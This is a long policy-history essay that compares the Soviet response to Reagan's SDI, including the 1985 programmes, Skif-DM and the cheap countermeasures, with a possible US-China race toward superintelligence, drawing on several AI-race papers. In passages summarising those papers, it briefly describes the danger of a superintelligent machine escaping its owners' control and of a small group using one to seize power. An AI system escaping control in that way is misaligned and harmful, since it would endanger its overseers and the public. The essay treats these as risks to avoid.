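On 14 October, Gorbachev gave two accounts of the summit. On television he accused the United States of trying to exhaust the Soviet Union economically and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Gains for Geneva Talks*, called SDI "the symbol of obstruction to the cause of peace". In the Politburo, according to a record released by the National Security Archive, he said Washington was wrong to think that an arms race could exhaust the country or that SDI could give the United States superiority. Perhaps he was trying to look confident in front of colleagues who had just watched him fail. Still, people who cite the television speech as evidence that SDI was working should also consider the Politburo speech.

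On 30 October Gorbachev made a concession on SDI itself when the Politburo discussed a new position that would let the United States test in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered the concession serious, and Savranskaya and Blanton judge that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms for research. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* also noted hints of Soviet flexibility about what testing the ABM Treaty permitted.

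Moscow got nothing in return. When Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, raised his new proposals on the treaty in November, Shultz refused to discuss them. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan and force out some of the aides who had worked on the summit.

### The end of linkage

In early 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger and former defence secretary Harold Brown, visited Moscow. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) records a conversation in which American visitors told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that further progress was impossible while Moscow insisted on settling all the issues as one package. At the end of February Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) that did not require any limit on SDI.

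A popular account credits the change in Soviet policy to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December. Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linkage at a Moscow conference in February, with Gorbachev in the audience. Westwick doubts that one man just back from seven years in exile could have reversed Soviet policy. Gorbachev also already had the idea, since he had told Kennedy a year earlier that he could accept a separate deal.

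After Gorbachev stopped linking an INF agreement to SDI, he made further concessions. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty and Washington Summit* (2007) describes how the Soviet position changed significantly to meet American demands, including by agreeing to give up the SS-23, a shorter-range missile. Gorbachev was willing to go further than the Americans expected or could reciprocate. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987. (Podvig's article dates the summit to September, but State Department records in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989* date the meetings and the signing to December.) Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. In exchange, it secured the removal of the American missiles over which it had walked out of talks in 1983, but it got no concessions on SDI.

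At the summit, Reagan said the United States intended to deploy SDI. Gorbachev told him to go ahead: "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

Podvig treats this as the moment when Moscow effectively dropped the issue. Westwick thinks Moscow kept pressing it for longer. Gorbachev still argued against space weapons at the Moscow summit in May 1988, and Soviet negotiators tied cuts in strategic weapons to SDI until 1989. By then Washington had reduced its commitment to the programme and was turning from beam weapons to small interceptor rockets, which could not attack targets on the ground. The two historians differ partly because Podvig describes what Soviet leaders believed about the danger, while Westwick describes what their negotiators continued to demand. But if Westwick is right that Moscow feared attack from space, confidence that Soviet missiles could get through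 a shield would not have removed that fear.

### Whether Moscow was still afraid when it gave way

The timing of the Soviet concessions suggests that fear of SDI did not produce them, since Moscow did not concede most when it was most afraid. Up to Reykjavik, fear led Moscow to make a demand that Washington refused, and the dispute blocked agreement on everything else. Moscow made its binding concessions in 1987, after Gorbachev had begun to question whether that fear was justified.

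Defenders of the concession view can reasonably reply that Gorbachev dropped linkage because he was desperate. He had told his colleagues that they must retreat even on very important questions to avoid a new stage of the arms race, and less than five months later he retreated on SDI. On this account, Reagan was right to hold out at Reykjavik, because he kept his programme and still got a treaty fourteen months later.

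Gorbachev's remarks about SDI in particular present a difficulty. In March 1986 he suggested to his advisers that they were too afraid of it. This was months before the Reykjavik summit, so he could not have been consoling them about its outcome. Before the summit, his scientists had also told him that Soviet missiles could defeat a defence cheaply with decoys and multiple warheads, even in the unlikely event that the defence worked. His remark to Reagan in Washington is weaker evidence, because a negotiator who has just given up a demand will naturally say that he no longer cares about it.

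Podvig argues that Soviet leaders dropped linkage as they became confident in their countermeasures, but his dates do not quite fit. The detailed plans for countermeasures reached the leadership in July 1987, and the government approved them in August, some five months after Gorbachev untied the package in February. The plans can help explain why he was so relaxed in December. For the February decision, Podvig cites a memo from late January in which Soviet planners considered what would happen if both sides halved their forces and the United States then abandoned its treaties. Moscow also dropped linkage first for intermediate-range missiles, which took less confidence than dropping it for strategic missiles, the main target of SDI.

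Most likely, Gorbachev wanted an agreement because he feared another round of the arms race, and could sign one because he gradually decided that SDI was a smaller part of the danger than he had thought. SDI may have added to his fear of an arms race, along with the American missiles in Europe. Falling oil prices, a stagnant economy and his own wish to abolish nuclear weapons gave him other reasons to settle. The records do not show how much each contributed.

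These accounts imply different policies for a government thinking of announcing an ambitious capability. If Gorbachev gave way out of desperation, the government should keep its rival worried and refuse to bargain the project away. If he gave way because he had stopped worrying, the announcement of SDI mainly delayed the deal, and the government would do better to persuade its rival that the project is harmless, or to say less about it from the start.

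Reykjavik suggests a third policy: frighten the rival with a program, then trade limits on it for concessions. Moscow was offering concessions in return for limits on SDI, and Shultz wanted to make the trade. But Reagan sincerely believed in his shield, which alarmed Moscow but also made him reluctant to bargain it away. The two countries did not sign a treaty cutting strategic weapons until 1991.

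## The case that declared superiority starts a race

A rival that hears a declaration of superiority may try to build the announced capability first. Several papers on AI warn American policymakers about this, though they mostly criticise racing itself rather than announcements, and they reason from what superintelligence might do, not from SDI. If they are right, a government could start a race just by convincing its rival that one is under way. The Soviet Union approved a large programme two years after Reagan's speech, and its records show what such a race can look like to a participant.

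### The argument against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two beliefs that people who want America to race usually hold. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should want to avoid a race.

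If China feared for its nuclear deterrent, it could try to steal the results of an American project or attack its data centres. Better security would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer catch up by stealing. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways America could avoid it. China might fail to grasp the stakes, but then it would not be racing and America would have no reason to race either. America might hide the project, which would be very hard with data centres of the necessary size. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety.

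Winning the race would also be dangerous. A machine that could defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its owner too if it escaped control, and an increase in ability sudden enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop controls. If the machine stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier.

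*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is racing or probably will. The paper argues that racing is a bad idea even if all four are true, mainly because it harms safety work. Much of that work consists of testing models for dangerous abilities. A test is useful only if the developer can stop when a model fails it, and a country determined to finish first is less able to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Laws and international agreements are even harder to speed up than research.

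The newest of these papers, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), describes three dangers: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the resulting AI. It shares two authors with the 2025 paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent. But it adds that inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, while nobody can count AI capability in that way, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

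Rendall and colleagues also weaken one of Katzke and Futerman's premises. They think policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that this makes a preventive war less likely. The same skepticism should make a deliberate race less likely too, at least until someone builds a machine that convinces policymakers.

### Whether the rival would race anyway

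Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Mateusz of Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined the case for racing and writes that advocates say this more often than they say a race would be worth starting. If China will race regardless, declaring an ambitious goal does little harm.

This reply treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Their illustrative scores give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

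That very low threshold depends on the score of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect a lone racer to face war, a machine it cannot control or the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, the state should hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. If it were worth 11, the state should race whatever its rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a country would be better off as the sole owner of superintelligence or in a world where nobody had it. Somebody who shares Aschenbrenner's hopes for an American victory would presumably choose sole ownership.

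Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a self-interested state would build superintelligence. In it, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they go ahead and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. The example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup at home, which the rest of the paper discusses.

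Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum approach the same question by changing the scores in a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, so racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so on these scores a cautious government would race. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and the more important part of their case is that one country's choice affects the other's. Racing may persuade a rival that it needs to race too, while a state that holds back can still use deterrence, inspections and agreements to discourage its rival from starting. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, because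 they don't think any rival is.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, but they think the American story of a race could push it into one. Mateusz gives the same warning about the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for an AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. He repeats a journalist's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

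None of this shows how much an announcement can do by itself. Katzke and Futerman think a public promise to cooperate is a fairly weak commitment, because no realistic promise can outweigh a state's fear for its survival. If they are right, a public boast about dominance should also be weak evidence, and a sensible rival would pay more attention to what the other side was building.

Mateusz offers the atomic bomb and the space race as the clearest examples of one country's project provoking another's. But America built the bomb in secret, so SDI is a better test of how rivals respond to an announcement. SDI also fits a scenario that Mateusz thinks people have neglected, in which two countries race towards a decisive technology that cannot be built in time.

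### What the Soviet government approved in July 1985

On 15 July 1985 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large research programmes, without committing anyone to deploying the results. The first, D-20, covered ground-based missile defences and belonged to the Ministry of Radio Industry, which had always handled such work. The second, SK-1000, covered space-based and anti-satellite weapons and belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft.

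Podvig traced the history of the individual Soviet projects and found that most of them were older than SDI. The plans still looked like a race, especially SK-1000, which included research on using beam weapons to destroy missiles as they rose, the most ambitious part of the American programme.

| Project | Programme | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 and A-235 | D-20 | Defence of Moscow and other important centres | Government approval in 1978 |
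| S-550 | D-20 | Movable defence of especially important sites | Continued a project from the early 1960s |
| Skif | SK-1000 | Laser in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 |
| Kaskad | SK-1000 | Interceptors in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 |
| Energiya-Buran | SK-1000 | Heavy rocket and space shuttle | Long before SDI |
| Kamin | SK-1000 | Space mines | New in 1985 |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Interceptors launched from the ground to attack satellites | New in 1985 |

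Both new projects in the table were for attacking satellites, so even the new work was only partly an attempt to build a Soviet shield. D-20 looked even less like SDI. Its main project was the next version of the defence around Moscow, which the 1972 treaty allowed. It also included Sambo, a scheme to protect missile silos by throwing metal rods at warheads just before they hit.

Besides SDI, Soviet officials that summer were watching Washington openly discuss whether to stop observing the limits in SALT II, an agreement on long-range weapons. Podvig thinks this added to an impression in Moscow that arms control as a whole was collapsing, and so made a confrontational programme easier to approve.

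The decision came almost 28 months after Reagan's speech. The Soviet Union reacted much faster to a different American weapon, a rocket that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite. The US Air Force tested it for the second time on 13 November 1984, and two weeks later the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar rocket for the MiG-31 fighter. The American tests had not yet included hitting a satellite, and Soviet engineers must have prepared their proposal beforehand. Even so, working hardware seems to have prompted a copy more quickly and directly than a presidential speech about a distant goal did.

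### How the defence industry used the American programme

The Soviet ministries that built weapons also proposed them. By the early 1980s, some of their most exotic proposals had done so poorly that engineers needed a good reason to ask for more money for them. The government had ended Terra-3, a long effort to shoot down warheads with lasers, in 1978 because it did not work well enough. By 1984, Skif had been going for eight years without producing any hardware, because nobody had a laser suitable for use in space.

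The Soviet defence industry had long argued that the country must have whatever the Americans had, and with SDI the American president had endorsed weapons much like those the industry was already designing. Westwick writes that the Ministry of General Machine Building pushed especially hard to match SDI. One of its design bureaus had drawn up battle stations armed with beams or projectiles. The ministry's main analysis institute was a prime source of what a Soviet laser scientist called the "hotheads", who believed the most alarming speculation about American space weapons.

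Sceptical scientists could not stop the ministry. The Velikhov commission doubted that beam weapons were close, but internal reports also recommended more research in the field, and Podvig thinks this recommendation may have helped the industry make its case. Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would make war more likely, but they had no alternative plan, and the defence industry normally ignored such concerns when making decisions. By the summer of 1985 the industry had the only complete programme ready for the leadership to approve.

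The contents of SK-1000 are perhaps the best evidence of what the ministry was doing. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite project then under way, among them navigation and communication satellites and the Mir space station, which would have done little to counter a missile shield. Podvig suggests that the industry packaged these projects with the anti-SDI work because it expected more reliable access to resources.

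He infers this motive from the package and from interviews with two senior designers. His reading is persuasive, but the ministry did not write the motive down. It also doesn't explain every decision. In 1984, for instance, the ministry ordered a demonstration version of Skif that would carry a laser developed for aircraft. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI prompted the order. He thinks the more likely reason was that the huge Energiya rocket, which would launch it, was nearly ready.

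Rendall and colleagues suspect that something similar is happening with AI in the United States. They observe that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign dangers that suited their interests. They do not discuss the Soviet ministries, but the same thing could happen in China. A Chinese company or ministry could quote the White House's talk of "global AI dominance" in its next request for money. Chinese leaders would not have to believe that America could achieve dominance to find the request harder to refuse, any more than Soviet leaders had to believe in a perfect shield.

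### The laser spacecraft without a laser

The clearest case of SDI speeding up Soviet work is Skif-DM, also known as Polyus. Before July 1985, the ministry planned to launch a demonstration spacecraft with a laser by the end of 1987. The July decisions brought the first flight forward to 1986. Engineers could not finish the real spacecraft in that time, so the order was for a mock-up with little working equipment. The government also brought forward the first launch of the Energiya rocket.

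Hurrying an almost empty spacecraft into orbit made little military sense, but it gave the industry something to show the people in Moscow who controlled the money. Podvig writes that Energiya and Skif-DM could show that Soviet industry was capable of building complex systems in space, and so justify the rest of the programme.

The flight slipped to the spring of 1987, and the engineers used the delay to add a radar, a low-power laser for tracking and a set of targets to release and follow. The spacecraft would also test a way of venting gas from a future high-power laser without pushing itself off course. Westwick describes it as 37 metres long and weighing 80 tons. It was too big for the rocket's nose cone, so the engineers strapped it to the side.

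By then Gorbachev had insisted at the Reykjavik summit that America keep its space weapons in the laboratory, and a Soviet weapons test in orbit would have made that demand look ridiculous. In February 1987 the officials in charge of the flight cancelled the experiments with the targets and the venting system. The Politburo nearly cancelled the launch too, and approved it only at the last moment. On 15 May Energiya flew well, but Skif-DM failed to reach orbit and fell into the South Pacific. Westwick says it was upside down when it fired its engines.

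Podvig and Westwick agree that the Soviet leadership restrained its own space weapon because the weapon was interfering with diplomacy, but they disagree about some less important details. Westwick writes that Gorbachev personally forbade the tests at the last minute, while Podvig credits a state commission three months earlier. Podvig is more specific about which experiments the commission removed, and the two accounts may describe successive steps. Podvig blames the crash on a software error and Westwick blames a faulty sensor, though both describe a guidance failure. Podvig thinks the crash was lucky for Moscow, since a successful flight would have complicated its efforts to limit weapons in space.

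All work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September 1987, although nobody formally ended the project. Podvig also found no evidence that SK-1000's research on beam weapons continued after that year. Westwick, who thinks Soviet anxiety about SDI lasted longer, points to a Soviet test of an X-ray laser in late 1987, so not all such research stopped at once.

### What the race cost

Podvig thinks it unlikely that the July 1985 programmes put any measurable strain on the Soviet economy, though that is where the spending should appear if SDI helped to bankrupt the country. The most expensive items, the Moscow defence and Energiya-Buran, were already under way. Most of the other projects never got beyond research on paper, and the ones that did were among the cheapest. The package was supposedly comparable in scale to the American programme, but partly because the ministries had included so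 much of their existing work.

He says the industry used SDI to raise its funding, but also that the expensive projects needed no additional resources when they joined the new programmes. Both could be true if the extra money was modest, or if the ministries were mostly protecting budgets they already had. But he argues from the age and progress of the projects, not from records of what each ministry spent before and after 1985. Bringing Skif-DM forward must have cost something. The evidence makes a ruinous new burden very unlikely, but it can't put a figure on the smaller one. Even if the response was cheap, SDI could still have added to Gorbachev's fear of another arms race.

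### Europe and China

A declaration aimed at one rival may also influence countries that are only watching. The obvious possible examples from these years are Eureka and China's 863 Programme. France proposed Eureka, a European scheme for joint research on civilian technology, in 1985, shortly after Washington had invited its allies to take part in SDI. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, urging him to keep China from falling further behind in advanced technology. Their letter led to the 863 Programme, which is named after the year and month of the letter.

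The timing makes it plausible that SDI influenced both programmes, but it does not show how much, because European governments were already worried about American and Japanese electronics and China was already trying to modernise its science and industry. Both programmes covered fields such as computing, automation and new materials, and neither planned to build a national missile shield, so they were not in a race for the same capability. At most, SDI may have given European and Chinese officials another argument for investing in technology they already wanted, much as it did for the Soviet ministries.

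### Why the Soviet race stopped

The Soviet record partly supports the view that a rival will race anyway. Soviet engineers had been working on space lasers and missile defences for years before Reagan's speech, and many of the projects would have continued without it. But a declaration can still matter a good deal when work is already under way. SDI helped Soviet industry turn scattered projects into a national programme, add new ones and rush a spacecraft towards launch.

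The leadership reversed much of this within about two years, partly because of arms control. After the Geneva summit, talks with Washington gave Soviet officials who disliked the July programmes the alternative they had lacked, and each step towards an agreement made it harder for the industry to defend its projects. Gorbachev also needed time to gain control of his government. Westwick notes that Gorbachev was still trying to appease the military and security establishment until early 1986, and cleared out the Defence Ministry only in 1987.

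Technical disappointment also helped, because by 1987 the Soviets expected a much smaller role for the ground-based defences than they had in 1985, and the military had set unrealistic requirements for future systems. The coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles would also remove some of the weapons that the Moscow defence was supposed to stop. Work on that system slowed but continued, and the military accepted it for experimental service in December 1989. The system predated SDI and complied with the 1972 treaty, so its justification did not depend on Reagan's speech or a new arms race.

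Podvig argues that without progress on disarmament, both countries would have entered a new round of the arms race whether or not SDI's technology worked. The Soviet leadership had little confidence that it could control its own defence industry, and he sees a very real prospect that the industry would have deployed some of its systems.

In both games in the AI papers, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a state should race if its rival is racing. The Soviet leadership instead stripped the weapon experiments from Skif-DM and let the project die while the United States was still pursuing SDI and refusing to limit it. Part of the explanation is that the Soviet Union had an option the games leave out, which was to get its missiles past an American shield. Soviet scientists thought this would cost much less than building a shield.

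## The case that declared superiority invites cheap countermeasures

American officials recognised this problem early. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, the arms control adviser, said in a speech in Philadelphia that the United States should deploy a missile defence only if it could survive an attack on itself and was "cost effective at the margin", meaning that extending it cost less than defeating it. The Reagan administration adopted both conditions as policy. If a defence fails the second, the other side has a good reason to respond, because it can cancel each extra dollar of defence for less than a dollar.

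The rivals of a country that leads in AI can do a similar calculation, but they also have to account for the risk that some of their options would lead to war.

### The cost-exchange test

Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead and its share of a missile cost $20 million, and an interceptor costs $10 million. If every interceptor hit its target, the defender could stop each new warhead for half of what the attacker paid for it. But if an interceptor hits only half the time, the defender has to fire four to be more than 90 per cent sure of stopping a warhead, since the chance that all four miss is one in sixteen. Four interceptors cost $40 million, twice the price of the warhead.

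Decoys make the exchange much worse for the defender. Suppose the attacker adds nine decoys at $500,000 each, and the defender cannot tell them from the warhead. The attacker spends $4.5 million, and the defender needs 36 more interceptors, which cost $360 million. Even if a sensor ruled out eight of the nine decoys, the last one would still use up $40 million of interceptors.

Nitze's test compares the cost of the next step on each side, not the size of the two economies. This weakens the argument that SDI could have exhausted the Soviet Union. A country with a much smaller economy can keep up indefinitely if it pays $4.5 million each time its rival pays $360 million.

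### The Politburo's request

Soviet engineers had been working on countermeasures since at least 1984, without a common plan. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence what Soviet nuclear forces should look like if the two countries agreed to reduce them. It also asked the military and the defence industry how to speed up work on countermeasures to an American missile defence, especially its parts in space. The two requests were connected, because a missile defence could more easily stop a smaller force.

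In July 1987 the Soviet Defence Council received two programmes for countering SDI. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would protect Soviet missiles and get them past an American defence, and Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") would attack the satellites on which the defence depended. The government approved Protivodeystviye on 8 August.

The two ministries in charge had also won approval in 1985 for SK-1000 and D-20, the programmes meant to match SDI, and they again included much work that was already under way. Podvig traces Protivodeystviye to SP-2000, a broad plan to modernise Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers. One project in that plan would have put long-range cruise missiles on helicopters. Another, a gliding warhead called Albatros, came from the only Soviet missile design bureau that had no intercontinental missile in development. Podvig thinks the bureau proposed Albatros to get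 one. So the industry's interests influenced the countermeasures as well as the attempt to copy SDI, but this time the industry mostly knew how to build what it was offering.

### How the countermeasures would have worked

A space-based defence has its best chance of destroying a missile during the boost phase, the few minutes when the missile's engines are burning. The missile is bright and easy to find during this phase, and it still carries all its warheads. Several of the Soviet measures would have made the phase shorter or less useful to the defender.

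One possible countermeasure was to use faster-burning engines. Suppose a laser needs ten seconds to aim at a missile and destroy it, and the attacker launches 300 missiles at once. If the engines burn for 300 seconds, each laser can destroy 30 missiles, so ten lasers are enough. Cutting the burn time to 100 seconds raises that number to 30. The lasers are on satellites, most of which are over some other part of the world at any given moment. If only one in ten is in range, the defender has to increase its fleet from 100 satellites to 300 to counter the faster engines. A faster-burning missile can also finish its burn lower in the atmosphere, where the air protects it from some weapons. Kataev's papers include a poster showing the lowest altitude at which interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could each destroy a missile.

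Soviet engineers also planned to rotate the missiles and cover them with heat-absorbing material. A laser destroys a missile by heating one patch of its skin until the skin fails. If the missile spins, the heat spreads around its body and the laser has to stay on it longer. A laser that needs twenty seconds per missile instead of ten can destroy only half as many, so the defender again has to buy more satellites.

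The most unusual idea was to give each missile several second stages. The large R-36M2 would have carried eight, and the RT-23UTTH between five and ten. After the first stage burned out, the missile would have split into separate rockets, so the defender would have faced several targets while the engines were still burning. The designers estimated that this would greatly improve the chance of getting through without much reducing the weight the missile could carry.

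Warheads that survived the boost phase would have coasted through space among decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon can travel alongside a warhead and look much like it from a distance. The engineers also studied warheads that could manoeuvre or glide, which would have been harder to intercept because their paths were less predictable.

Kontseptsiya-R was a more direct plan to attack the satellites. Its two main weapons were the Kontakt rocket for the MiG-31 fighter and IS-MU, an upgrade of an older ground-launched system. It also included Amulet, a plan to give the Moscow missile defence a non-nuclear interceptor that could reach satellites in low orbit. Satellites follow predictable paths, and an attacker can choose when to strike. It needs to destroy only enough of them to open a gap while it launches its missiles. An American defence in orbit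 could therefore have failed Nitze's survivability condition even if it had met his cost condition.

Part of Protivodeystviye was meant to protect missiles from an American first strike, the other half of the Soviet fear, rather than to get them through a shield. One scheme would have moved missiles among many shelters so that the attacker would not know which ones to hit. Another would have placed silos 0.5 to 1 kilometre apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10. Building on that scale would presumably have been expensive, so the Soviet response was not limited to cheap countermeasures.

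### How cheap they were

Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. In his 2013 article, Podvig claimed more broadly that countermeasures to missile defence would have cost no more than 5 per cent of the Soviet version of SDI. In his longer study, he gives figures only for Kontseptsiya-R and warns that Soviet cost estimates are very unreliable. The comparison with SK-1000 also makes Kontseptsiya-R look especially cheap because SK-1000 included a space shuttle and the Mir space station.

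These estimates do not settle Nitze's question either, because they compare the cost of countermeasures with the cost of a Soviet attempt to copy SDI, not with what the United States would have had to spend to overcome the countermeasures. Still, most of the countermeasures used proven technology, while the American plan depended on several breakthroughs. The Soviet side of the contest was very probably cheaper, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

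Moscow saved even more by not deploying the Protivodeystviye measures, which were contingency plans in case the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union was also partway through replacing its missiles and did not expect to deploy the next generation until about the mid-1990s. It could wait to see whether the Americans built anything, then include the countermeasures in missiles it was going to buy anyway.

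These plans came too late to explain why Gorbachev dropped linkage, but they probably made Soviet leaders more confident about accepting the missile cuts that followed. Plans were enough because the American shield was also only a plan, and would have taken longer to build than the countermeasures.

Podvig finds that uncertainty about a shield led the Soviet Union to start several projects to build missiles that could defeat a defence. The resulting loss of performance was too small to discourage anyone. Some supporters of SDI had hoped the uncertainty would instead persuade Moscow to stop investing in large missiles.

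### What outlived the Soviet Union

By 1990, Albatros, IS-MU and another anti-satellite weapon, Naryad-V, had survived the competition for funding and reached flight tests. The Soviet foreign ministry tried several times to end IS-MU to strengthen its hand in arms talks. The industry replied that the country might need the weapon against SDI satellites, or as something to bargain with. IS-MU was in service from April 1991 to August 1993, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved.

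Naryad-V would have launched its interceptors from ordinary missile silos, and planners at one point discussed having as many as a hundred. It made a single test flight as a weapon, in November 1990. Its upper stage later became a civilian rocket stage, but some interest in the weapon remained, and engineers described the system to President Vladimir Putin in 2002.

Albatros lasted longest. The government cancelled its missile in 1989, but the designers kept the gliding warhead and flew it several times between 1990 and 1992. Russia tested the warhead again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to new American missile defences. In December 2019 Russia announced that Avangard, the weapon descended from it, was in service. A simpler single-warhead design succeeded the cancelled missile and became the Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997, and the first mobile regiment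 entered service in 2006.

A government that announces an ambitious weapon may therefore still face the countermeasures after abandoning it. SDI helped start work that Russian designers could resume years later, although Russia also had other reasons to build new missiles, and later American defence programmes gave it more.

### Following the AI leader

The cheapest way to counter a rival's AI lead may be to stay close behind. This is partly a form of racing, because the follower ends up with nearly the same capability. But the follower can succeed without winning, by keeping the lead too short for the leader to do much with it.

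One way to follow is distillation, in which a developer sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower pays for the answers but not for the failed experiments behind the leader's model. Chinese companies can also publish open models, which anyone can download and run. This makes it harder for American companies to control who has advanced AI or to charge a high price for it, though it does not bring China closer to the frontier. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts tend to consider applying and spreading AI as important as having the best model.

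Following the United States has worked quite well for China so far. Anthropic and Drexel both put China only months behind in 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report a similar estimate from two of their critics, who use it to question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the lag could suddenly matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade of research done in a year. At that speed, a country six months behind would be missing five years of research at today's pace. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has less computing power to run them.

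A leader can also make distillation harder by keeping its best model to itself. It would lose the income from selling access, so the follower has some protection while AI companies depend on customers. But a government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might accept that loss. The follower would then have to steal the model or work out the methods itself, and would spend far more than it does now. A rival can follow cheaply at the present pace, but it can't count on doing so when a leader is close to a decisive advantage, which is the situation it has most reason to fear.

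### Protecting nuclear forces

A rival with nuclear weapons might not need to keep up in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large AI lead is unlikely to let one country conquer another that can still destroy some of its cities. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks the leading country's rivals will be similarly secure even if AI makes that country enormously rich.

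To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a nearly perfect missile defence or a first strike that destroyed practically every weapon. If the rival has 200 weapons hidden on submarines, trucks and aircraft, and the leader has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, it still has nearly a one in five chance of missing at least one. The leader would also have to trust these figures without having tested the attack, since nobody can rehearse a surprise strike on another country's entire arsenal. Fearon thinks the same lack of testing would make even a very capable AI's predictions of success hard to believe.

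The rival also has ways to make the problem harder. It can add decoys, and it can keep the systems that control its weapons off outside networks, so that a cyberattack has less to reach. It can choose routes and timing by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict without information about the toss. It can also deliver weapons without missiles. Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defences.

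An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute also argues that AI would help the side hiding its weapons as well as the side looking for them. For instance, fake signals could fool automated sensors, and underwater drones could imitate submarines. The essay predicts that any decisive advantage would be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

These measures are probably cheap for a country that already has a varied nuclear force, at least compared with trying to overtake the leader in AI. Like the Soviet countermeasures, they use mostly familiar technology to protect one essential thing. Because they protect only that, they would not stop the leader from dominating world trade in AI or from helping another country win a conventional war over less vital territory. Fearon also accepts that trying to restore secure retaliation could create new dangers, as new weapons and mutual suspicion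 make a crisis harder to manage.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident that nuclear deterrence would survive a superintelligence. Even if they are wrong, a government might share their fear and act on it. The Modern War Institute's essay therefore advises American officials to avoid sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen a nuclear competition with both Russia and China that the United States may no longer be able to dominate. This is one of the few warnings in the AI literature about the declarations themselves.

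### Withholding minerals and chips

A rival could also try to slow the leader by cutting off what it needs to build AI hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, both used in electronics, and in 2023 it began to require licences for gallium exports.

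Withholding minerals looks very cheap because the lost sales are tiny compared with the value of the products that depend on the minerals. But it becomes less effective over time. Higher prices give other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, and manufacturers look for substitutes. The restrictions also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, including customers whose goodwill China might want to keep.

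Interfering with Taiwan's chip shipments would do much more damage to American AI, but it is not a cheap countermeasure, because it could start a war and might cut off chips that Chinese companies use.

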